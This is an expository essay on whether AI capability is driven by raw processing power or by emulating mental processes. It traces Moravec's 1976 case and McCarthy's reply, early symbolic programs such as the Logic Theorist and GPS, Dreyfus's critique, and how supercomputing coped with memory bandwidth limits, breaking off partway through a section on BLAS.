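# Processing power versus emulation of mental processes as the driver of AI capability

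## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about what limits such machines. Some think the limit is processing power, so that what a machine can do depends mostly on the computation available to it and little on whether anything inside it resembles human thought. The opposing view, in its plainest form, is that a machine can't match what minds do unless it emulates a mind by reproducing the internal steps a person or a brain takes to reach a result.

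A second claim comes from supercomputing, the branch of computing that builds and programs the largest machines for science. Moving data in these machines often takes longer than doing arithmetic on it. Programmers found that they could partly make up for this by working at a higher level of abstraction, in larger or more summary units. Together with the first claim, this suggests that a machine could do the brain's work without reproducing the brain's internal communication, though whether that inference holds depends a good deal on what "higher level" means.

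### Processing power and bandwidth

Processing power (also called computation, or compute) is the amount of arithmetic a system can do, either per second or in total over a task. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: an addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Rate and total are easy to mix up. A graphics processor that the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, uses as an example does 6.2 trillion FLOP/s, so a full day's work on it comes to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. (Older writers count in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which is a looser measure of the same thing.)

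Bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, or between processors. To add two long lists of numbers, a processor has to fetch two numbers and store one for every addition. At four bytes a number, that is twelve bytes of traffic per FLOP, so Sandberg's graphics processor would have to move some 74 trillion bytes a second to run at full speed. Its memory can supply far less, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Engineers call the number of operations per byte moved the arithmetic intensity of a computation, and for adding lists it is only one twelfth.

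A raw count of operations per second can badly overstate what a machine will do. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave an example from 1992 in his answer to the economist Robin Hanson. He had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot's mapping program onto a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors in a grid. The program kept having to line up two grids of data in new ways, and the communication delays held it to about 40 MIPS (million instructions per second), while the ordinary workstation on his desk ran at 20. So anyone who says that processing power determines capability has to mean the speed a machine reaches after delays in moving data are counted.

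### Three ways to raise the level

The level of abstraction of a computation is the size and kind of unit used to describe it or carry it out. The unit might be a single number or a whole matrix, a single neuron or a group of neurons. People use "raising the level of abstraction" to refer to three different practices.

One way is to use larger operations. A teacher with thirty exam papers to mark and an answer key in an office down the corridor can walk to the office for each paper, or bring the key back and mark the whole pile. She gives the same marks but walks less if she brings the key back. Similarly, supercomputing programs can operate on whole matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), so that they use each byte more times once it has arrived.

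A coarser model needs less computation but can answer fewer questions. A traffic planner who counts only the cars per minute on each road has far less data to handle than one who follows every car, and she can still predict where jams will form, but not where a particular car went. In neuroscience, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents through a nerve cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. Sandberg suggests that the simpler model may get the behaviour right, which would cut the computation by a factor of about ninety, but only if the currents don't matter to what the modeller wants to know.

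In higher-level programming, the programmer states the desired result, and a compiler (the program that translates this into machine instructions) decides how the data move. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts programming languages among the many abstractions that people have adopted because computation was scarce. But higher-level programming reliably saves only the programmer's effort, and whether it also reduces data movement depends on the compiler. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that even a moderately efficient high-level language ran ten times slower than the best hand-written machine code.

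### Three kinds of copying

"Emulation" also needs defining. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) uses square roots to separate three levels at which one can describe a system: the function it computes (the square root), the procedure it follows (Newton's method, for example), and the physical implementation. Newton's method for the square root of 2 starts with a guess, averages the guess with 2 divided by the guess, and repeats: 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142. A device that looks the answer up in a table computes the same function by another procedure. A person with a pencil can follow the same procedure as a computer running Newton's method, but the physical implementation is different.

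Someone who wants to copy a mind has the same choices. Emulating neurons means copying the implementation. Emulating reasoning steps means copying the procedure, as the early AI programs did when they worked through puzzles using the steps people reported using. Imitating outputs means copying only the function, so that the machine gives the answers a person would give but can reach them by any method.

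Researchers on brain emulation use the word more strictly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Even a strict emulation can therefore leave some detail out. A model that matches the outputs by other means is called a simulation. The report's example of a simulation is a language model, a program that learns to produce text, trained on one person's diary. It would write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. A diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the brain of the person who wrote it.

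This is a good argument against imitation if the aim is to preserve a particular person, but a weaker one if the aim is a machine that can write, which doesn't require the diarist's actual childhood. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect the diary model to fail in novel situations, an objection that bears directly on capability. How far it applies to a system trained on the writing of millions of people is a separate, empirical question.

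The kinds of copying need separate names because a person can reject one and still borrow freely from another, as Moravec did. In the 1998 exchange, he called it a "giant mistake" to seek full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought, an objection to copying reasoning steps. Yet his own plan was for robots to roughly retrace the stages of vertebrate evolution, with engineers occasionally looking at biology's solutions.

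### Sorting a thousand numbers

Sandberg gives sorting as an example of a task that a machine does without following human steps. A computer sorts a list of a thousand elements in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour.

If the thousand numbers have three digits and are written on cards, a person can sort them by dealing the cards into ten piles by last digit, gathering them up, and repeating this for the middle digit and then the first. That makes 3,000 placements, which at a second each take fifty minutes, or most of the hour. A standard computer method, merge sort, splits the list into short runs and repeatedly merges sorted runs into longer ones. It needs about 10,000 comparisons, which a processor doing a billion simple steps a second finishes in around ten microseconds.

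Suppose the sorted list were instead produced by emulating the person. At Izhikevich's 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, emulating 100 billion neurons for the fifty minutes of card-dealing would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, not counting the connections between neurons. Nearly all of that computation would go to seeing the cards, moving the hands and thinking about unrelated things.

So emulation is unnecessary for at least some mental work, and can be very wasteful. The sorting example doesn't show much more than that, because sorting has an exact definition and programmers know several complete procedures for it. Nobody has an exact definition of a good essay or a wise decision, and the human way of producing them might include something that a shortcut would lose.

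### Where the inference could break

The argument that joins the two claims is roughly that the result is what counts, and a machine can often reach the same result through a description in larger or coarser units, which needs less data movement. So a machine that does the brain's work need not move data as the brain does. If that's right, the saving is valuable, because data movement is the biggest obstacle to copying a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory capacity and the links between processors, and no longer raw processing power.

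Nobody seems to have defended the whole chain as a single thesis, so it is best treated as a conjecture to test. In his 1976 essay, Moravec argues for raw power and discusses processors with limited links and programs that operate on whole arrays, but he never argues that the array operations make up for the limited links. Sandberg comes closest to the conclusion by suggesting that an AI might spend energy only on "higher-level representations rather than billions of neural firings". But he is discussing energy, not the movement of data between memory and processors, and he adds that people cannot say whether this is so until they understand intelligence.

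The argument is most likely to fail where it moves from one sense of "higher level" to another. With matrices, a higher level means larger operations, which give the same answer while moving less data. For a brain, the argument needs a coarser model that discards detail and still thinks as well, and success with matrices is no evidence that such a model exists. Even the sorting example is a problem for the argument, because the computer sorts faster by working at a lower level. Sandberg points out that people sort slowly because they use general-purpose thought, which is high up in the system, while a computer sort uses a compact representation more like low-level neural circuitry.

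Some traffic may also be hard to summarize. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, considers a machine whose working memory must connect every item to every other. A thousand items then need about 500,000 links, and two thousand need about 2 million, so the memory could hardly grow. Loosemore's answer relies on the slowness of neurons rather than on abstraction. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, so electronics that reproduced only the brain's high-level functions could run several orders of magnitude faster before bandwidth became the problem.

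Scarcity may be what produces abstraction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people have to build deep models of the world and of each other because they can think much faster than they can communicate. A machine with fast communication channels may not need such models and so may never acquire them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to pass on human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* raises a related question about what happens to the simplifications people made when computation was scarce as it becomes more plentiful. On this account the two claims conflict, since a machine with power to spare has less reason to abstract. They are most compatible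 when computation is plentiful but bandwidth is limited.

### Strong and weak readings, and a third answer

The first claim also has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that any reasonable program will reach human-level ability with enough computation. The weak reading is that computation is usually the bottleneck and that emulation is unnecessary.

Hanson asked Moravec why, if progress really follows computing power, most AI researchers shouldn't be fired and their salaries spent on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a toy model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines became fast enough. Ten researchers with the same total budget could afford fast enough machines in year 14, but Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He granted that in extreme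 cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". So even Moravec, about as committed an advocate of raw power as the field has had, was defending the weak reading, that power was "the pacing factor" under the conditions of the day.

The weak reading itself has two halves that needn't go together. A reply to Moravec's essay, filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), rejects the argument that machines should use neural nets because animals have them, on the ground that a designer has options evolution lacked. So far it sides against emulation. It then doubts that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and supposes that existing computers could get there if someone programmed them well enough. (It does concede that the shortest path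 may include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted.)

This is the third answer, that algorithms and data determine capability. Hanson made a more careful version of the argument. Moravec had cited chess, image analysis and speech recognition as fields where progress tracked the speed of the machines. Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to lack computing power, and had worked instead on problems where the shortage was of knowledge. Progress in the first group is therefore weak evidence about the second. In the same exchange, the neural-network researcher Wlodzislaw Duch recalled the Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but produced rather little. Speed, Duch wrote, is "just one necessary condition". Moravec himself estimated that intuition requires terabytes of accumulated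 knowledge as well as processing power, which partly concedes the point about data.

A current proponent of the compute view concedes the same part. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that only about seven things matter. The first is raw compute, the second is the quantity of data, and the third is the data's quality and breadth. The rest are the length of training, an objective that scales, and two items to do with numerical stability. Amodei said that cleverness and new methods don't matter very much, and that this is basically the view in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". So the current disagreement with the third answer is mostly about algorithms.

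Sorting shows how much computation a better algorithm can save. Comparing every number in a list of a thousand with every other takes about 500,000 comparisons, fifty times as many as merge sort. For a million numbers, the gap is about 25,000-fold on the same hardware. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that in AI it has recently grown about threefold a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown 1.5-fold and spending on hardware 2.5-fold. They multiply the three to get growth in "effective compute" of roughly tenfold a year. On those figures, a laboratory that bought no new chips could still reach the same performance each year with a third of the computation it needed the year before.

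## 1950s to 1976: programs that copied human reasoning, and Moravec's case for raw power

Some of the earliest AI researchers tried to copy the steps of human reasoning without modeling neurons. Their best-known program was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in elementary symbolic logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon (1958) presented it as a theory of how people solve such problems. They hadn't fitted the program to records of people solving problems, but they had built it in the "firm belief" that a workable program would have to use many of the processes people use.

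### The Logic Theorist

The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. To prove "a implies c", it looked for a known theorem of the form "a implies b" and then tried to prove "b implies c". Newell and colleagues trace its proof of "p implies p". The program first looks for a known theorem it can turn into "p implies p" by replacing letters, and finds none. Another method leaves it with the task of proving "p", which is impossible because p could be any statement. Then it finds the known theorem "p implies (p or p)". That leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove, which is an axiom. To shorten the search, the program quickly tested formulas for similarity and tried substitutions in only about a tenth of the theorems it knew.

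The experiments ran on JOHNNIAC, a computer that did about 15,000 operations a second. The researchers loaded the axioms of Principia Mathematica, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, and gave the program the first 52 theorems of its second chapter in order. The program proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, which is under a million operations, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. Having earlier theorems in memory helped a great deal. The program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the preceding theorems, took fifteen minutes with the axioms and one earlier theorem, and failed with only the axioms. Newell and colleagues saw this as a similarity to people, who also do better when they can build on intermediate results. It's weak evidence, because almost any method that reuses its own results would behave the same way.

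Their argument against brute force was better. The main alternative they had devised was to search all possible proofs, and they estimated that it would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. In 1958 that settled the matter. But a thousand years at JOHNNIAC's speed is about 5 × 10^14 operations, and the graphics processor in Sandberg's example could do that many in under a minute and a half, if the search divided neatly among its circuits. (The relief is only temporary, since each extra step in a proof multiplies the work.)

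A better algorithm also removed the need to copy people, much sooner. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without any rules of thumb. Faster hardware can't account for that, because no computer of the period was millions of times faster than JOHNNIAC. Logic this simple allows mechanical shortcuts. For instance, anyone can check whether a formula with three letters always holds by trying the eight combinations of true and false, although this doesn't give a proof from the axioms. So the 52 theorems were a poor test of whether a machine has to reason like a person.

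### Means-ends analysis and thinking aloud

The General Problem Solver (GPS) followed in about 1957. It was meant to separate the general method of solving problems from the details of any one subject. Its central method was means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, applies an operation that reduces it, and repeats. Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), explains the idea with simple algebra.

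To solve 5X + 2 = 3X + 10, a program using this method compares the equation with the goal, an expression of the form "X = some number", and removes the differences one at a time. The equation has an X on the right-hand side and the goal does not, so the program subtracts 3X from both sides to get 2X + 2 = 10. It then subtracts 2 from both sides to remove the 2 added on the left, which gives 2X = 8. Finally, it divides both sides by the 2 multiplying X to get X = 4. A program without this method could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until one fitted, but it would never finish if the answer were 22/7.

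To find out whether people worked this way, the researchers gave someone a logic problem and asked them to think aloud while solving it. They then compared the transcript (the "protocol") with the program's own list of steps (the "trace"). Many of the mechanisms in GPS had come from studying such transcripts, so some agreement was expected. Dreyfus examined a comparison that Newell and Simon had published in 1961. They said the program explained the person's behaviour with five exceptions. One involved a rule that allowed the solver to go from "A and B" to A, and also from "A and B" to B. The person applied both forms at once to a formula, while GPS went through a separate cycle for each. In another, the person saw that an earlier step should have changed only the left-hand side and went back to correct it, which GPS had no mechanism for doing.

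Dreyfus thought that a theory with five unexplained exceptions was no theory. That seems too harsh for a first model of one person's thinking, but he was right that every exception was handled by assuming that more steps of the same sort were going on unnoticed. If the transcript matched the trace, that counted as support, and if it didn't, the missing steps were assumed to be unconscious, so it's hard to see what result would have counted against the theory.

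Dreyfus had a broader objection, which he illustrated with a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working-through "counting out", and held that programs could only count out. He thought the player could not have found the rook by checking the pieces one by one. This example isn't very convincing, since there are at most sixteen pieces to check. It is much harder to explain how a player senses that something interesting is happening in one part of the board, and no program at the time could sense this.

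Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle copy the brain's implementation by simulating its physics and chemistry, but he denied that anyone had found its procedure. He concluded that some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing prototype. This follows only if a machine has to get its results the way people do, and two of his own examples, Wang's program and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, suggest that it doesn't. By Dreyfus's account, Samuel's program was not designed to simulate human thinking, and it beat a former Connecticut champion.

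### The physical symbol system hypothesis

By 1976, Newell and Simon had turned their approach into the general hypothesis that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. Such a system is a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions built from them, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression stands for a thing if the machine can use it to affect the thing or to behave in a way that depends on the thing. The hypothesis claims that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence.

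This is a looser requirement than copying a person's steps, because a program could satisfy it while solving problems in a way no human ever has. It still implies that people and intelligent machines must be the same general kind of thing. Newell and Simon based that claim on two decades of programs that solved problems and psychological models that fitted human behaviour. They also cited the lack of any well-specified rival, which is a fair reason to keep working on a hypothesis but a weak reason to believe it. The phrase "large enough" allows for processing power to matter, but they don't specify how large in the hypothesis.

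Newell and Simon firmly opposed relying on processing power. If each position in a problem allows B choices and a program looks D steps ahead, there are B^D possibilities to search. With thirty choices at each step, a computer a million times faster can look only about four steps further, because 30^4 is 810,000. Chess programs searched up to a million branches, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred and relied on about 50,000 remembered patterns. Newell and Simon therefore considered brute force an unpromising way to play good chess, though chess machines later proved them wrong.

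Newell and Simon made one exception, for seeing and hearing, where programs did worst. They attributed part of the human advantage there to the special-purpose parallel hardware of the eye and ear. Two months later, Hans Moravec, then a graduate student working on computer vision at Stanford, based much of his argument on the same gap between humans and programs.

### Animals and aeroplanes

Moravec's essay of May 1976 begins by arguing that intelligence has evolved several times. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. Octopuses have since evolved a brain that encircles the gullet, and in a film by Jacques Cousteau one works out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. Birds do some of their learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack, and crows can tell at a glance how many objects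 are in a group of up to seven, while people can do this only for three or four. If blind evolution reached similar abilities by several routes, those abilities can't depend on one very special design.

Moravec's animal examples are a reasonable argument against having to copy the human brain in particular. They are weaker evidence about machines without neurons, because all of those animals have them. In Moravec's account, the animals have the size of their nervous systems in common. He gives about a thousand neurons for a slug, a million for a bee, a billion for an animal that sees images, and a hundred billion for anything near human intelligence.

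He also explains why a designer might want power to waste. Suppose each of a device's thirty parts could be one of two types. Finding the best combination by trial takes 2^30 attempts, or about a billion. Building the device from six subassemblies of five parts each takes only 6 × 32 = 192 attempts, plus perhaps 64 more to plan how they fit together. The result will probably use more parts than the best design and run less efficiently, but a designer with plenty of parts can have a working device almost at once. This is higher-level programming in the sense defined earlier, because it saves the designer effort by using more hardware.

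Moravec's main analogy is flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that it was possible, but people who tried it with too little power for the weight, like Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found it "heartbreakingly difficult". With enough power, Moravec says, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics once they have bad aeroplanes to learn from. He saw AI researchers as being in Langley's position, spending their effort on computational shortcuts that might not exist. Faster machines would let them test rival schemes.

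The analogy supports the value of experiments well. It is a weaker argument for what power can do alone, since a shingle can't be steered even if it flies. It also implies a threshold below which more power brings little visible progress, which makes the history hard to interpret. Moravec notes that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, yet the results were "embarrassingly sparse". He concludes that the machines were still far too small, but someone who thought power was not the bottleneck would also have predicted sparse results.

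### The visual system against a PDP-10

Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, to find out how far short the machines fell. He counted simple operators that each do one small job, such as detecting edges, at every point of a picture.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec assumed that each picture has a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation in the retina, so he supposed that the brain applies a thousand operators to each picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, so the brain would apply 10,000 operators a second, each to a million pixels.

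On the KA model of the PDP-10, a tightly hand-coded operator took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which is a sixteenth of a million. A million-pixel picture would therefore take 160 seconds. The number of machines needed to keep up with the eye is

10,000 operators per second × 160 seconds per operator = 1.6 million.

Moravec then allowed for the fact that a computer needn't apply every operator to every part of every picture. He granted "an order of magnitude" for this and came down to 100,000 machines. (That is really a factor of sixteen.)

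The weakest assumption in Moravec's estimate is that every layer of the cortex does as much computation as a layer of the retina. Moravec describes successive layers as producing more and more abstract representations. If the later layers process edges and shapes instead of a million separate points, they may have far fewer units to process, which would lower the estimate.

The figure of 100,000 machines is also for programs in machine language. Moravec estimated that the job would take 10 to 100 times as many machines, or one to ten million, in interpreted Lisp, where another program reads the instructions and carries them out one at a time. Lisp was much easier to write, and he describes the choice as a trade-off between design time and efficiency. In this case, programming at a higher level increases the amount of hardware needed, when hardware is already scarce.

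### Computing power as unpredictability

Moravec wanted a measure that would apply to brains and computers alike, and he took one from information theory. A stationary rock computes very little, and one sign of this is that anybody can predict what it will do next. A system that computes a lot keeps changing state in ways that are hard to predict. If a system can move to any of several next states, with probability p_i of moving to state i and an expected time t_i for doing so, its compute power is

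CP = sum over i of −p_i log2(p_i) / t_i,

in bits per second. When there are N equally likely next states and each takes time t, this becomes log2(N)/t. A device that jumps to one of eight states at random every second has a power of 3 bits per second, and a clock whose every tick is predictable has none.

In one microsecond, the KA-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 2^27 possibilities, or 27 million bits per second. But many sequences of instructions lead to the same result in a different order. Assuming that order never matters, Moravec divided the number of possible outcomes after a second by the number of ways to arrange a million instructions, which left 8.5 million bits per second. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change every millisecond, which gives 40 trillion.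 (Earlier in the essay he puts the human nervous system at a hundred billion neurons, but at this level of precision it hardly matters.)

| System | Compute power on Moravec's measure, bits per second |
|---|---|
| KA-10, best possible machine code | about 10^7 |
| One user's share of a KA-10 | about 10^6 |
| The same, in a compiled high-level language | about 10^5 |
| The same, in an interpreted language | about 10^4 |
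| A KA-10's components, rewired for each task | about 10^12 |
| Human brain | 4 × 10^13 |

Moravec put the gap between the brain and the KA-10 at a factor of about a million, roughly what he had got from vision. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he discounted the computer for redundant sequences but not the brain. He treated every neuron as if it fired half the time and independently of all the others. A neuron that fires ten times a second is silent in 99 milliseconds out of 100, and by his own formula it yields about 0.08 bits per millisecond instead of 1. That correction alone cuts the brain's figure twelvefold. The measure also counts noise as computing, so a box that tossed a million coins every microsecond would score 10^12 without doing any useful work.

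In the row for rewired components, Moravec estimates that the electronics of a single KA-10, rearranged to suit one task, would have come within a factor of forty of the brain. So most of his millionfold gap came from using a general-purpose machine, and relatively little from a shortage of components. Moravec says this himself, and adds that rewiring would take too much of the programmer's time.

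Moravec expected the gap to close by 1986. A machine slightly weaker than a KA-10 cost about $1,000, and he predicted that prices would fall a thousandfold in ten years, so a million dollars would buy a million such machines. The forecast was far too optimistic. His desktop workstation in 1992 ran at 20 MIPS, about as fast as twenty KA-10s, and he had predicted prices at which that much power would cost about $20 in 1986. His 1998 estimate of the power needed was also about a hundred times higher.

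### Many processors and how to program them

A million small computers are useful only if they can exchange data. Moravec considered one large shared memory, which offers the most bandwidth, but a memory with a thousand or a million ports would have cost much more than the processors. He chose a network of sorting circuits based on a design by K. E. Batcher. Every processor sends one message at the same moment. The network sorts the messages by destination, then by priority, and delivers to each processor the highest-priority message addressed to it. Undelivered messages return to their senders, which can try again.

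Moravec proposed to deal with scarce bandwidth mainly by adding more of it. With 1,024 processors, a message would take two microseconds to arrive, and each processor could send a new one every 0.7 microseconds, carrying 40 bits of data. That is a generous allowance, more than one 36-bit word for each KA-10 instruction. With a million processors, each would have the same data rate, but the delay would triple and the number of chips per processor would rise from about four to about thirteen.

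The second claim is more evident in his software. He sketched a parallel version of Lisp in which a processor evaluating F(a, b, c) passes a, b and c to three other processors and waits for the values. He also proposed adding array operations to Algol, another programming language, so that one instruction could add or multiply whole tables of numbers. He observed that programs written with such operations ran much faster on ordinary computers than the usual Algol programs, because they spent nearly all their time in a few carefully hand-coded routines.

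This is consistent with what he said about Lisp, though it looks like the opposite, because the speed of high-level code depends on how much work each instruction does. Suppose an interpreter takes 50 steps to work out what an instruction means and one step to add two numbers. An instruction that adds a single pair of numbers then takes 51 steps, while one that adds two lists of a thousand numbers takes 1,050, or about one step per addition.

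Something similar holds for communication. To start an array operation on 1,024 processors, Moravec would have one processor message two others, each responsible for half of the array, and so on down. This takes ten rounds of two microseconds each, so the last processor starts after about 20 microseconds. If each processor then does a single one-microsecond addition, the machine spends nearly all its time passing messages, but if each has a hundred numbers to add, it spends most of its time on arithmetic. Moravec comes nearest to saying that larger operations can substitute for bandwidth when he briefly notes that keeping larger pieces of an array in one processor may be more efficient because it reduces message handling.

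### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had invented Lisp, answered within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that squid use their light displays to communicate, and he thought most of evolution's two billion years had involved very simple organisms. Biologists could settle both points, but neither weakens Moravec's argument much. If anything, the second helps it, since it means that intelligence took less time to evolve. McCarthy also suspected that he himself had misread the passage on neural nets and that Moravec was only comparing nerves with hormones, which the essay confirms.

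McCarthy's central doubt, that even a billionfold increase in power would be enough with the ideas of the time, can now be tested. A billion KA-10s come to about 10^15 instructions a second, which some 160 of Sandberg's graphics processors could roughly match, so anyone could run the programs of 1976 on such hardware. They probably would not do well. A billionfold speed-up lets a search with thirty choices at each step look only about six steps further ahead, and a faster GPS would still have no way to go back and correct a mistake. It is less clear what counts as the ideas of the time. Researchers already had simple artificial neural networks that learned by adjusting their connections, and if those count, his doubt is much harder to defend.

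McCarthy's other point was that existing computers might be enough if well programmed. Only a success could settle this, because a failure might always mean that nobody had found the right program. Memory may have been a bigger obstacle than speed. A slow machine eventually finishes its computation, but the KA-10's main memory held only 9.4 million bits, a little over a megabyte, and Newell and Simon expected that a program playing chess like an expert would need very large stores of knowledge. Disks could have held more, but the machine would have had to move data constantly between disk and memory.

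Moravec had written that there were known brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and McCarthy called this "simply false". Even by what was known in 1976, Moravec's claim held for games and theorems but not for most other AI problems. In Newell and Simon's terms, solving a problem by search requires a way to generate candidates and a test that recognises a solution. In chess the test is checkmate, and in logic it is the rules of proof. Nobody in 1976 could write down a test for having understood a photograph or translated a poem well, and Moravec didn't offer one in his essay.

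McCarthy's best argument uses Moravec's own numbers against him. If vision takes a thousand operators and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, he should have been able to show a machine seeing one still picture as well as a person does, only very slowly. Nobody could do this, and the obvious explanation is that nobody knew which thousand operators to apply.

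Moravec's best answer would have been that power matters most while people are still looking for the method. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher can process fewer than 200 pictures a year, far too few for trial and error, while at a tenth of a second each, 200 pictures take 20 seconds. On this view, the millionfold increase is needed mainly for the experiments, and the finished program might need much less. McCarthy allowed for something like this when he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" that increase. His concession is difficult to test directly, because nobody can observe what researchers would have achieved with better ideas alone on their 1976 computers.

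## 1979 to 2009: how supercomputing coped with scarce bandwidth

Moravec's 1976 plan depended on enough bandwidth to keep a million processors busy. Over the next three decades, computer makers sped up arithmetic much faster than data movement, so programmers had less and less bandwidth per operation. They mainly coped by doing more operations on each number once it arrived. This worked extremely well for some computations and hardly at all for others, and it isn't obvious in advance which kind a brain resembles.

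### The memory wall

A processor fetches most of its data from DRAM, the cheap chips that make up a computer's main memory. DRAM has limited bandwidth, and it also has latency, the delay between requesting a number and receiving it. The US National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) found that both improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. The floating-point speed of ordinary microprocessors rose by 59% a year from 1988 to 2004. Their memory bandwidth rose by only 23% a year after 1995, and latency fell by 5.5% a year. At those rates, the number of operations a processor can do for each number it receives grows thirteenfold in a decade. In 1988, one floating-point operation took six times as long as a memory access, but by 2004 a processor could do more than a hundred operations during a single access.

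Bandwidth was scarce mostly for commercial reasons. The National Research Council pointed out that manufacturers in 2001 could make chips that passed over a trillion bits a second through their pins, 26 times the bandwidth of a microprocessor of that year. They built microprocessors with less because they were designing for personal computers and business servers, and the scientific market was too small to pay for more. Buyers of custom machines could still get more bandwidth. The Japanese NEC SX-6 received one number from memory for every two operations it could do, while an Intel Xeon received one for about every nine.

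Programmers and chip designers can hide latency by requesting numbers well before the processor needs them. An ordinary machine of 2004 had to keep more than 100 requests in progress at once to use its full bandwidth. But early requests don't increase the bandwidth itself, so that limit is harder to get around.

The computer scientists Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, worked out where these trends would lead. Processors already had caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. If a fraction p of accesses find their data in the cache, the average access takes

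t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m,

where t_c is the time to reach the cache and t_m the time to reach main memory. Wulf and McKee assumed that the cache would always keep up with the processor, so t_c stays at one cycle, or one tick of the processor's clock. They also assumed a perfect cache, which misses only when a program touches a location for the first time, and they put such misses at 1% of accesses. Main memory was four times slower than the cache at the start. With processors improving by 80% a year and memory by 7%, the cost of a miss would grow by a factor of 1.68 every year.

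By 2005, a miss would take about 726 cycles, and the average access would take 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 726 = 8.25 cycles. About one instruction in five refers to memory, so once the average access takes more than five cycles, memory alone determines how fast a program runs, and a faster processor doesn't help. Wulf and McKee called this point the wall. They projected an average of 98.8 cycles for 2010.

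Wulf and McKee added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", since every earlier forecast of an end to faster computers had failed. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) credited larger and more elaborate caches with delaying the problem. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wulf and McKee had already assumed a perfect cache, which misses only on first accesses. *The Memory Wall Fallacy* makes a better objection, which is that they kept the miss rate fixed. Suppose a program uses each number 100 times. One access in 100 is then a first access, as Wulf and McKee assumed. If the program uses each number 10,000 times, only one access in 10,000 is a first access, and the predicted average access time for 2010 falls from 98.8 cycles to about two.

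How soon memory bandwidth limits a program depends on how often the program reuses the data it fetches. Programmers had some control over this reuse, and those in numerical computing had been working to increase it since the 1980s.

### From vectors to matrices

In 1979, Charles Lawson, Richard Hanson, David Kincaid and Fred Krogh published the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, or BLAS. BLAS was a set of standard routines for Fortran, the main language of scientific computing. Programmers called a routine by name, and each computer maker could supply a version tuned to its own machine. The 1979 routines worked on vectors, which are lists of numbers.

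A typical one computes y = αx + y. It multiplies every number in the list x by a constant α and adds the results to the list y. For lists of length n, this takes n multiplications and n additions, or 2n operations. The processor has to read x, read y and write the new y, which moves 3n numbers. That gives 2/3 of an operation per number moved, however long the lists are.

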